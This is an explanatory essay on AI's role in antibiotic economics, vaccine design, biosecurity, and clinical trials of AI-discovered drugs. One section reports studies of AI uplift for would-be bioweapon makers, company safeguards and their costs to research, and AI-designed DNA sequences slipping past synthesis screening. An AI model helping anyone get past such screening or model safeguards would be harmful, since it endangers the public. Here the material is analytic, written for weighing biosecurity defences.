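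Other companies give up earlier. In 2025 Spero Therapeutics dropped an antibiotic that was ready for Phase 2 trials, although several US government agencies had helped pay for it (Fierce Biotech's *Spero halts development on another antibiotic in latest reprioritization*). The same year the World Health Organization (WHO) counted 90 antibacterial products in human trials, down from 97 two years before, and considered only 15 of them innovative.

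### Paying for antibiotics that stay on the shelf

Governments can help by paying for research. The US health research agency ARPA-H awarded Phare Bio $27 million to develop 15 AI-generated candidates to the preclinical stage (MedPath's *ARPA-H Awards $27M to Phare Bio for AI-Powered Antibiotic Discovery Platform*), and CARB-X gave Basilea $6 million for its Phase 1 trial. Such grants lower the cost of developing a drug, but they don't create a market for it.

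Under a subscription, the government pays a fixed sum each year for access to an antibiotic, however much of it doctors use. The company then has no reason to push sales, and doctors can hold the drug back without bankrupting it. In 2022 England's National Health Service began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics. The UK has since expanded the scheme and now offers between £5 million and £20 million a year for each drug, depending on how valuable it is. pharmaphorum's *AI can help us build a new, more precise, antibiotic pipeline* calls the scheme a promising start but says other countries need to join in.

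At the top rate, ten years of British payments would come to £200 million. Britain buys only a few per cent of the world's medicines, so if other rich countries paid in proportion, a good antibiotic would easily earn back its costs. The United States matters most because it is the largest market. The PASTEUR Act would have the government sign contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion per drug, spread over up to ten years. Its 2023 version would have set aside $6 billion in total, enough for two to eight antibiotics. The bill failed to pass in three successive Congresses.

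Collins thinks philanthropists could fund new antibiotics. He estimates that about $20 billion would pay for 15 to 20 of them, including the trials, and that this would be enough to deal with resistant bacteria for several decades. Finding the candidates would cost a few tens of millions of dollars, less than 1% of the total.

### Which steps would faster frontier AI shorten?

A slowdown would do little harm to the search for antibiotic candidates. Collins's group used small specialised models and a few chips, far below any limit governments are likely to set. De la Fuente told Scientific American that AI can already find candidates in hours, compared with three to six years by older methods, so there isn't much time left to save. General-purpose AI helps mainly with programming. For example, Molly Bartlett, who prepares training data for antibiotic research at Imperial College London, uses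 Gemini to find errors in her code, and she could keep doing so during a pause.

Better AI could save more time between finding a molecule and testing it in people. GARDP (2026), a nonprofit that develops antibiotics, says that only one or two of every 10,000 early compounds become approved drugs, compared with about one in ten of those that enter Phase 1, so roughly 998 or 999 of every 1,000 compounds fail before anyone takes them. A more capable general-purpose model might predict which molecules will fail, suggest changes to them and work out how to make them. If it halved the one to two years that Phare Bio expected to need for NG1 and DN1, patients could get the drugs six months to a year sooner. This is a forecast, and some of the gain may come from specialised tools such as SyntheMol-RL instead.

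Human trials would be harder to speed up. Each patient's result comes quickly, but researchers have to find enough patients with the right resistant infection, and these patients are often very ill and scattered across many hospitals. Today's language models can already help find them by searching medical records, so hospitals wouldn't have to wait for better models.

AI cannot make hospitals buy drugs they are trying not to use. It could reduce the losses if it prevented enough expensive trial failures, but making discovery free would save less than 1% of Collins's $20 billion. So for now, a year's slowdown in frontier AI would probably delay few antibiotics. Developers already have more candidates than they can afford to test, and they are abandoning drugs as advanced as Spero's for reasons other than a shortage of ideas.

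Delay would do more harm if governments fixed the market, because companies would then be waiting for better molecules instead of money. It would also do more harm if advanced AI could design drugs that stay effective for much longer. Collins hopes to find molecules that attack bacteria in several independent ways, so that one mutation would not be enough for them to survive. In the laboratory, about four in every 100 million gonorrhoea bacteria could survive NG1. If a drug had two independent targets and each was that hard to escape, fewer than two bacteria in a million billion would survive. Collins still expects bacteria to become resistant to any antibiotic eventually, but a drug that stayed effective for 50 years instead of ten would save many more lives, and doctors would have less reason to hold it in reserve.

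## Vaccines, and the risk of engineered epidemics

Vaccines against epidemics find buyers more easily than new antibiotics do. In 2020 governments ordered billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine before the main trials had finished. Vaccines therefore show how much time AI could save when money is not the obstacle. But a model that helps biologists understand viruses might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic.

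### Where AI enters vaccine design

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a microbe, called the antigen, so that the body learns to recognise the microbe itself. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for the antigen, and the patient's cells build it. AI can help choose the antigen, keep it in the right shape, design the mRNA and, for influenza, predict which strains will spread.

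The choice of antigen matters because viruses mutate, and antibodies against a part that has changed may no longer work. Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*, looked for an antigen that would work against the whole group of coronaviruses that includes the causes of SARS and COVID-19. They used software to compare the known viruses in the group and calculate a "core" sequence as close as possible to all of them, then tested several variants of it in mice. In the variant they chose, a sugar molecule covers a region that differs from virus to virus, which directs the immune system towards the regions the viruses share.

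In guinea pigs, this antigen produced stronger antibodies against SARS and two bat viruses than a standard COVID-19 antigen, but after three doses the standard antigen did better against the COVID-19 virus itself. The new antigen also protected mice from the Delta variant as a booster after the AstraZeneca vaccine. But a second dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine protected mice too, so the experiment doesn't show that the new antigen prevents illness better.

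Many viral proteins change shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the later shape are often useless. Vaccine designers therefore try to lock the protein in its earlier shape. Kishko, Stuebler and colleagues (2025) did this at Sanofi for human metapneumovirus, which causes lung infections in old people, in *A Computationally Designed Prefusion Stabilized Human Metapneumovirus Fusion Protein Vaccine Antigen*. Designers can also attach many copies of an antigen to a tiny protein particle, which tends to provoke a stronger immune response. *From sequence to scaffold* reports six new particles designed with machine learning, starting from AlphaFold's predictions. Imaging confirmed that three had formed almost exactly as planned. When the researchers attached part of an influenza protein to one of them, mice made antibodies that neutralised the virus. Castro, Watson and colleagues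 (2025), in *Accurate single-domain scaffolding of three nonoverlapping protein epitopes using deep learning*, fitted three separate pieces of another lung virus, RSV, onto a single protein of fewer than 130 amino acids.

Writing the mRNA is a search problem. Most amino acids have several three-letter codes, so there are about 2.4 × 10^632 ways to write the COVID-19 spike protein. Some fold into stable molecules that last longer, and some use codes that human cells read more efficiently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm for optimized mRNA design improves stability and immunogenicity*, look for the sequence with the lowest value of:

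folding energy − λ × protein length × log(codon score)

A lower folding energy means a more stable molecule. The codon score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the codes suit human cells, and λ sets its weight. Their program, LinearDesign, finds the best sequence in 11 minutes. In mice, its COVID-19 vaccines produced up to 128 times the antibodies of a vaccine whose codes the team had optimised in the usual way.

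LinearDesign is a search method that doesn't learn from data, so many people would not call it AI. GEMORNA, a newer model, learns from a large collection of natural RNA. According to *Deep generative models design mRNA sequences with enhanced translational capacity and stability* (2025), its mRNA made cells in a dish produce up to 41 times as much of a test protein. An earlier version of the study, *Deep generative models generate mRNA sequences with enhanced translation capacity and stability*, found a smaller gain over a vaccine that people have taken. In mice, GEMORNA's mRNA produced four times as many antibodies as the Pfizer-BioNTech sequence.

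Influenza vaccines depend on a forecast. Health officials have to pick the strains about nine months before the season starts, as *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* explains, and by then the virus may have moved on. Between 2012 and 2021 the vaccine's effectiveness against illness that sent Americans to a doctor averaged less than 40%, according to *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025). The study describes VaxSeer, a system from MIT that scores each possible vaccine strain roughly as follows:

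coverage = sum over strains of (predicted share of infections × predicted match with the vaccine)

The MIT team tested VaxSeer on ten past seasons. Gordon, in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection*, reports that its choices beat the WHO's in nine seasons for the H3N2 subtype and matched or beat them in six for H1N1. The comparison was done on a computer and used laboratory measurements of the match as a proxy for protection. The developers of another forecasting method, beth-1, made predictions in advance and vaccinated mice with the chosen strains, which did at least as well as the current vaccine (*Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations*).

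### The vaccines closest to patients

The strongest results in people come from intismeran, a personalised cancer vaccine that Moderna and Merck are developing. It aims to stop melanoma, a skin cancer, from returning in patients who have had surgery to remove it. *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI* (Holen, 2023) describes how Moderna makes the vaccine. The company reads the genes in a patient's tumour and blood, and algorithms choose up to 34 mutated pieces of protein most likely to provoke an immune response. Moderna then makes an mRNA that carries instructions for those pieces. Another algorithm schedules production, because every patient needs a separate batch.

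Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports the full Phase 3 results from October. All 1,137 patients received pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, and two-thirds of them also received the vaccine, intismeran. After two years, 82.2% of the patients on both treatments were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of those on pembrolizumab alone. Doctors would have to add the vaccine for about eight patients to spare one a recurrence or death in that time. Severe side effects were about equally common in both groups. It is too early to say whether the vaccine helps patients live longer, although the companies report a favourable trend.

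An earlier Phase 2 trial had found a 49% reduction in risk, and The ASCO Post's *INTerpath-001 Trial of mRNA-Based Individualized Neoantigen Therapy Meets Primary and Key Secondary* reports that this figure still held after five years. Investors had hoped the later trial would match that result, and Moderna's shares fell 21%. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expect approval but wonder whether giving immunotherapy before surgery might work as well for less money.

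It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The treatment needs software, because nobody could sort through thousands of patients' mutations by hand in time. But the algorithms chose the targets for everyone who got the vaccine, so the trial can't show whether a simpler way of ranking mutations would have done as well. The mRNA technology, the fatty particles that carry it and the idea of vaccinating against a tumour's mutations all came from decades of ordinary research.

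South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine with a computer-designed part in June 2022. The vaccine, SKYCovione, came from SK bioscience and the University of Washington. In a Phase 3 trial with about 4,000 adults, it produced roughly three times the neutralising antibodies of the AstraZeneca vaccine. The computer-designed part is a protein ball, which scientists designed before today's AI tools existed, using Rosetta, a program based mainly on the physics of how proteins fold. The antigen on the ball came straight from the virus. Few people took SKYCovione, because most South Koreans had already had other vaccines.

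The University of Cambridge's *New universal vaccine technology could protect us* calls the university's coronavirus vaccine the first with an active component "designed entirely by computer simulations" to be tested in people. The vaccine seems to use the antigen that Vishwanath and colleagues developed, and the claim overstates the computer's role in designing it. Software calculated the starting sequence, but researchers chose the changes using what they knew about particular antibodies, and tests in mice showed which version was best.

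The first trial, in 39 healthy volunteers, found the vaccine safe. The university says the vaccine triggered immune responses to several coronaviruses, but Emirates 24|7's *AI-developed vaccine tested on humans shows limited results* (2026), a news agency report, says it failed to raise antibodies significantly, and Lutton (2026) calls the responses "modest". Nearly everyone already has antibodies from earlier COVID-19 vaccines or infections, which may make a further rise hard to detect. A larger Phase 2 trial is meant to show whether the vaccine gives broad protection. So far, the evidence for broad protection comes from animals.

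### What instant design would have saved in 2020

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is the best-documented example of design taking up only a small part of a vaccine's development time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized the vaccine's sequence.

| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the mRNA sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
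| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials and preparation for Phase 3 | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3, up to the main results | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

If a computer had designed the vaccine the moment the genome appeared, and nothing else had changed, the FDA would have authorised it on 16 December instead of 18 December, shortening the time from genome to authorisation by 0.6%.

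Most of the Phase 3 trial consisted of waiting for people to fall ill. Moderna gave about 15,000 people the vaccine and about 15,000 a placebo. By the main analysis, 11 people in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group had caught COVID-19 with symptoms:

efficacy = 1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

No model could have supplied those 196 cases, but one could help researchers find them sooner. Johnson & Johnson used machine learning to predict where infections would surge and placed trial sites for its own COVID-19 vaccine there. Bertsimas, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen*, estimate that this shortened the Phase 3 trial by six to eight weeks and let the company enrol 15,000 fewer people. They built the model and worked with the company, so the estimate may be too high. Even half that reduction in time would be more than ten times what designing the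 vaccine instantly could have saved.

The two-day design also rested on years of earlier work. While studying MERS, a related disease, scientists had found two small changes that hold the spike protein in its early shape. They published the method in 2017, and Moderna's vaccine uses the same changes. If the new virus had come from a family that nobody had studied, the design might have taken months or years, and AI could have saved much more time. In the extreme case of HIV, scientists identified the virus more than 40 years ago and still don't have a vaccine, mainly because they don't know how to make the immune system produce the right antibodies. Better AI might help, although nobody has shown that it will.

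After approval, the world had to wait for doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. A more potent mRNA might have eased the shortage. If an optimised sequence worked at a quarter of the dose, the same amount of mRNA would protect four times as many people. The mouse results for LinearDesign and GEMORNA make this plausible, but researchers would have to confirm it in human trials.

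### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The plan came from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccines. "Ready" means ready for a first authorisation and large-scale production, so most people would still wait longer for a dose. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley and colleagues, 2024) used a mathematical model to estimate that reaching the goal in 2020 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths.

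Compared with Moderna's 342 days, the plan has to save 242, and design can contribute only two of them. CEPI wants to find the rest by doing as much as possible in advance:

- Scientists would develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic and take some of them through early trials. When a new member of the family appeared, they would swap in its antigen and already know a good deal about safety and dose.
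- Hospitals would keep trial networks ready to start at short notice.
- Researchers would find early signs in the blood that predict protection, so that regulators could allow limited use before a full Phase 3 trial had finished.
- Factories would keep spare capacity and begin production before the results were in.
- Better surveillance would catch outbreaks sooner.

AI's main role in the plan comes before an outbreak. About 25 families of viruses are known to infect people, and researchers have to find a good antigen for each. CEPI has paid several groups to use AI for this, and methods like those behind the Cambridge vaccine might yield one antigen that covers many related viruses. AI could also look for early signs of protection in trial data. Once an outbreak has begun, researchers can use AI to choose trial sites, as Johnson & Johnson did, but the factories and hospitals have to exist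 already.

A vaccine trial can start within days of an outbreak being declared if a candidate vaccine is ready. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, a candidate vaccine was already in the country, and health workers gave the first trial doses four days later. The outbreak ended after 14 cases, too few to tell whether the vaccine had protected anyone.

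Political decisions can undo such preparation faster than AI can add to it. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Restoring that kind of funding would speed up vaccines more than a faster frontier model would, at least for viruses that scientists already understand.

### Could AI help someone start an epidemic?

General-purpose AI can explain published biology, suggest experiments and help work out why one failed. This is useful to a vaccine laboratory, but it might also help an attacker who lacks a virologist's training. Specialised models that design proteins or genomes might help a skilled attacker make a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature.

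Models now do well on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, got 44%. In a 2025 Anthropic test, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with the company's model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

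Good answers may not make an amateur competent in the laboratory, where much depends on practice. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the nonprofit research group Active Site. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that require skills relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

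This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but much less so about those of late 2026, which are far more capable. The trial also measured how much AI helps beginners, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence of the danger. Both companies use separate AI systems to monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out this danger.

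Such safeguards can make a model less useful for medicine, as happened with Fable 5 when Anthropic blocked biology questions early on. A narrower filter interferes less with research but is easier to get around. OpenAI has therefore begun to offer vetted institutions a version of its model that refuses fewer requests.

Developers of specialised models have tried leaving dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and the model performs poorly on those viruses as a result. But anyone can download the model and train it further on the missing genomes. As a later safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for and who they are. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-designed sequences could get past some of this screening. They helped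 suppliers improve it before publishing their findings, but the improved software still missed about 3% of the most worrying sequences. In most countries, no law requires companies to screen orders.

### Slow down until defences exist, or speed up to build them

Those who would slow AI down argue that each year of delay gives defences against engineered epidemics more time to catch up. A new model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, while vaccine factories, trial networks and systems for cleaning indoor air take years to build. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects only limited help from defences, because a virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised for huge numbers of people.

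Even the 100-day plan may be too slow against a deliberate attack. If health officials notice a new disease when 100 people have it, and infections double every week, about 2 million people will have been infected after 100 days. If infections double every three days, the virus will run out of people to infect before the vaccine is ready. Lockdowns would slow the spread, but an attacker could also release the virus in several cities at once. For this reason the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), puts more trust in protective masks, early detection and lamps that kill germs in the air, none of which needs more capable AI.

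One argument against slowing down is that epidemics also happen without any attacker. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a slowdown that delayed a broad coronavirus vaccine would leave everyone exposed for longer to the next natural outbreak. It might also do little to hinder attackers, who could use models that are already available for download, but defenders need the best tools for designing antigens in advance and spotting new outbreaks. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the programmer Vitalik Buterin calls for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that protect people more than those that help attackers. He doesn't argue for speeding up everything, and he takes the risks of superintelligence seriously.

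The COVID-19 timeline supports caution. Where scientists know the virus family, designing a vaccine faster adds almost nothing to the defence, so slowing frontier AI would barely weaken it. The argument for speed is stronger where they have no good antigen to start from, but much of that work uses specialised models that most proposed slowdowns would not affect.

It may also be possible to lower the risk without changing the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3% without further advances in AI, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test by Götting and colleagues. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models, the latter estimate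 fell to 0.4%. These are guesses about an event with almost no history, and most of the same experts had expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, when o3 had already done so. The model safeguards they considered also required developers to keep control of their models, which is impossible once anyone can download them.

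## How AI-discovered drugs have fared in clinical trials

No AI-discovered antibiotic is known to have entered a human trial, but more than a hundred AI-discovered drugs for other conditions have. None had full FDA approval as of autumn 2026. Some have finished early trials, and their results are the best evidence so far of whether AI produces medicines that help patients.

### Counting successes and failures

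A team at the Boston Consulting Group made the first attempt to count AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024). The team searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, those built around AI from the start, and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. AI had found the target for some, designed the molecule for others, and in other cases suggested a new use for an existing drug. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the study's percentages. Of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87%, compared with historical averages of 40% to 65%. Of the ten that had finished Phase 2, four succeeded.

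The IQVIA Institute published the other main count in 2026. As Roland explains, it took AI programmes at small drug companies, checked that each had used AI, and compared them with programmes at similar companies that had not. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, far more than in the comparison group. In Phase 2, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI programmes had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

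IQVIA's comparison is fairer than BCG's, which compared young companies with historical averages for the whole industry. A company with many candidates can drop the weak ones in Phase 1, but a start-up with only one or two has a strong reason to keep developing them, which would raise its Phase 1 success rate even if AI had contributed nothing. IQVIA compared small companies with other small companies, so its results should be less affected by this difference.

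A newer count includes more drugs but has less information about whether they succeeded. Haque and Sai-Palm presented *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, it found 117 drugs from 63 companies. Sixty of the drugs had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, though a drug can complete a trial without succeeding in it. BCG had counted ten Phase 2 completions two years earlier, so the totals evidently depend a lot on which drugs each team calls AI-discovered. Another tracker counts more than 173 AI-designed programmes in trials.

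### What a better Phase 1 is worth

A drug has to pass every stage to reach the market, so its chance at the start of Phase 1 is the success rates multiplied together:

chance of approval = Phase 1 rate × Phase 2 rate × Phase 3 rate × FDA review rate

With round numbers close to the industry averages, an ordinary drug entering Phase 1 has a 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 8.1%, chance of approval. If AI raises the Phase 1 success rate to 85% and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 13.8%. That is 1.7 times as high, the same ratio as 85% to 50%, because the later rates are unchanged.

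BCG's own estimate is similar. Santoro reports that BCG expects AI to raise a drug's chance of reaching the market from 5–10% to 9–18%. This forecast assumes that AI-discovered drugs will pass Phase 3 as often as other drugs have in the past.

The table follows 100 drugs from the start of Phase 1. The last column shows what would happen if AI improved Phase 2 by the same factor instead. Spending covers the trials and the FDA review, at the cash costs Sertkaya and colleagues found for each stage.

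| | Ordinary drugs | Better Phase 1 | Better Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 success rate | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Phase 2 success rate | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Drugs that enter Phase 2 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| Drugs that enter Phase 3 | 15 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Drugs approved | 8.1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Spending per approved drug | $386 million | $349 million | $296 million |

Either improvement produces nearly six more medicines per 100 candidates, which would be a large gain for patients. A better Phase 2 lowers the cost of each medicine by 23%, but a better Phase 1 lowers it by a little under 10%, because many more drugs then enter Phase 2, where most still fail.

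Those extra Phase 2 trials also need funding and patients. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), David Pearlman compares Phase 2 to a single-lane toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no faster than an old Toyota. He cites Bruce Booth, a biotech investor who believes in AI for biology but expects a glut of drug candidates to make the industry's research less productive in the near term. If trial capacity doesn't grow, some of the six extra medicines will have to wait or will displace other companies' drugs.

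### Small samples and easy targets

Ten Phase 2 results are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate between 12% and 74% (a 95% confidence interval). Combined with BCG's Phase 1 rate and the later rates used above, that range implies a 6% to 35% chance of approval. AI-discovered drugs could therefore be anywhere from slightly less likely to be approved than ordinary ones to four times as likely. The Phase 1 rate is more certain, but 21 successes out of 24 are still consistent with a true rate between 68% and 97%.

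The common claim that AI-discovered drugs are only average in Phase 2 depends on which average they are compared with. BCG's team compared the 40% success rate it found with historical rates and called it ordinary. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook compared the same figure with a current industry average of 29% and saw an improvement. But if the true rate were 29%, a group of ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. IQVIA, whose comparison is the better guide, found no advantage.

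Companies may also have chosen easy targets. If doctors already know what happens when a drug blocks a certain protein, a new molecule that blocks it is less likely to cause an unpleasant surprise in Phase 1, whether or not AI designed it. Roland found that AI programmes most often design a molecule for a known target. According to the text of their paper that garymarklevin reposted on Substack, Jayatunga and colleagues thought this was at most part of the explanation, because at least three molecules with new targets had also passed Phase 1. But three is not many, and even if each had only a 50% chance of passing, all three would pass one time in eight.

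Much of the BCG data came from the companies themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out, and companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, is less favourable than either BCG or IQVIA, concluding that AI-discovered compounds move through trials at about the same rate as others and that AI's main benefit may be to speed up the work before trials.

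### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule, so its trials test more of what AI might do than trials of most other AI-discovered drugs. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Even with existing drugs, patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

Insilico's software identified TNIK, a protein that one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. A generative model then designed a molecule to block it. The drug entered Phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after the company identified the target (*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*).

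*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and compared several doses with a placebo over 12 weeks. Besides safety, researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath, which falls as the disease progresses. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

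That is encouraging for a disease in which lungs normally only get worse. But the 71 patients were spread over several groups, so a few unusual patients could have shifted a group's average. Twelve weeks is also too short to find out whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

The first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), about 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year, with the main results due around October 2029. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, admitted that month that people throughout the company were a little nervous because they did not know whether the trial would succeed (Lin (2026), in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？*). When the results arrive, rentosertib will have been in human trials for about seven years, nearly three times as long as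 it took to get from a target to the first volunteer.

### Zasocitinib and the AI label

Zasocitinib, a pill that blocks a protein called TYK2, is much closer to reaching patients. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug company Takeda is developing it for moderate to severe plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. The FDA is giving the application priority review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

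If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, the company's head of research and development, Peter Tummino, would not apply the phrase "first AI-approved drug" to a molecule that dates from 2020. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists find an effective molecule, but because scientists already knew about the target, it is not evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

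A third candidate, GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma in two Phase 3 trials of 786 patients each. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Patients would need an injection only every six months. The trials' main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

### The drugs that failed

The lead drug at Recursion Pharmaceuticals, one of the best-known AI drug companies, was REC-994. It was intended to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial, these lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. But this early sign of benefit did not hold up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, along with two others. Rentosertib's Phase 2a result could also fail to hold up, so the drug needs a Phase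 3 trial.

Recursion is still testing REC-4881, a Takeda drug that AI suggested repurposing for an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths in the bowel. The typical patient had 43% less growth after three months. The trial should finish in 2027.

Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a drug for ALS, a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control the muscles die. The company tested it in a Phase 1b trial and measured neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerves release into the blood. The level should have fallen if the drug worked, but it rose, and the trial missed its main efficacy goal. Drugs that fail for this kind of reason normally do so in Phase 2. Verge has since shifted from developing its own drugs towards partnering with other companies.

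The software and drug company Schrödinger stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 because two patients had died from the treatment in a Phase 1 trial, which gave successive groups of patients higher doses. Schrödinger's software relies mainly on physics, much like the methods behind zasocitinib, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure for AI.

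DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with a Japanese partner for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug in human trials in January 2020. The companies said the early research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The drug's development ended two years later, although it had seemed safe in Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 also proved safe in a trial of 91 adults, but it did not relieve their itching or inflammation, and the company then laid off 180 people.

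Companies sometimes drop drugs to save money. Bristol Myers Squibb abandoned a drug from Exscientia in October 2025 as part of a $1.5 billion cost-cutting plan. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) suggests that the field's slow progress may have little to do with the technology's limits, and points to threatened American tariffs and restrictions on drug advertising, which could cut drug companies' revenues. These pressures may explain why some programmes lack funding, but not why BEN-2293 failed to relieve itching.

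### Better molecules, same targets

Santoro thinks AI-discovered drugs do well in Phase 1 but only average in Phase 2 because AI has made molecules better but has barely improved the choice of targets. He argues that AI can learn to design molecules well because chemistry and physics have firm rules and huge amounts of data. Choosing a target requires knowing what drives the disease, which researchers understand only in part, and nobody has collected the data a model would need to learn the rest. He would rather investors fund work on checking targets, predicting which patients will respond and designing better trials.

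Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who helped bring computers into biology, said in a public conversation with Ren that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, who all differ from one another.

BEN-2293 fits Santoro's argument well because it was safe but did not work. SGR-2921 fits less well, and Santoro goes too far in saying that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of bad molecules. If a quarter of AI programmes still fail in Phase 1, much of that problem remains.

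A larger gap in the argument is that in many of the programmes IQVIA examined, people chose the target and AI only designed a molecule to fit it. If such a drug fails in Phase 2, the failure may show that a good molecule can't make up for a bad target, but not whether AI would have chosen a better one. Rentosertib and VRG50635 come closer to testing how well AI chooses targets. So far rentosertib looks promising and VRG50635 has failed, but two drugs are far too few to settle the question.

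Santoro also expected Phase 3 trials to provide the first real answer by the end of 2026. Zasocitinib's trials have provided one, but the drug acts on a target that scientists already knew, and an answer for rentosertib is three years away.

### Drugs designed with older AI

Defenders of AI can reasonably reply to Santoro that most of the drugs now in trials come from much weaker AI than exists today. By Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, Phases 1 and 2 together take about three years and eight months. At that pace, a drug that finished Phase 2 by the end of 2023, in time for BCG's count, would have entered trials by about spring 2020. Its designers could not have used AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins, which came out in 2021, or the language models that now propose treatments and plan experiments.

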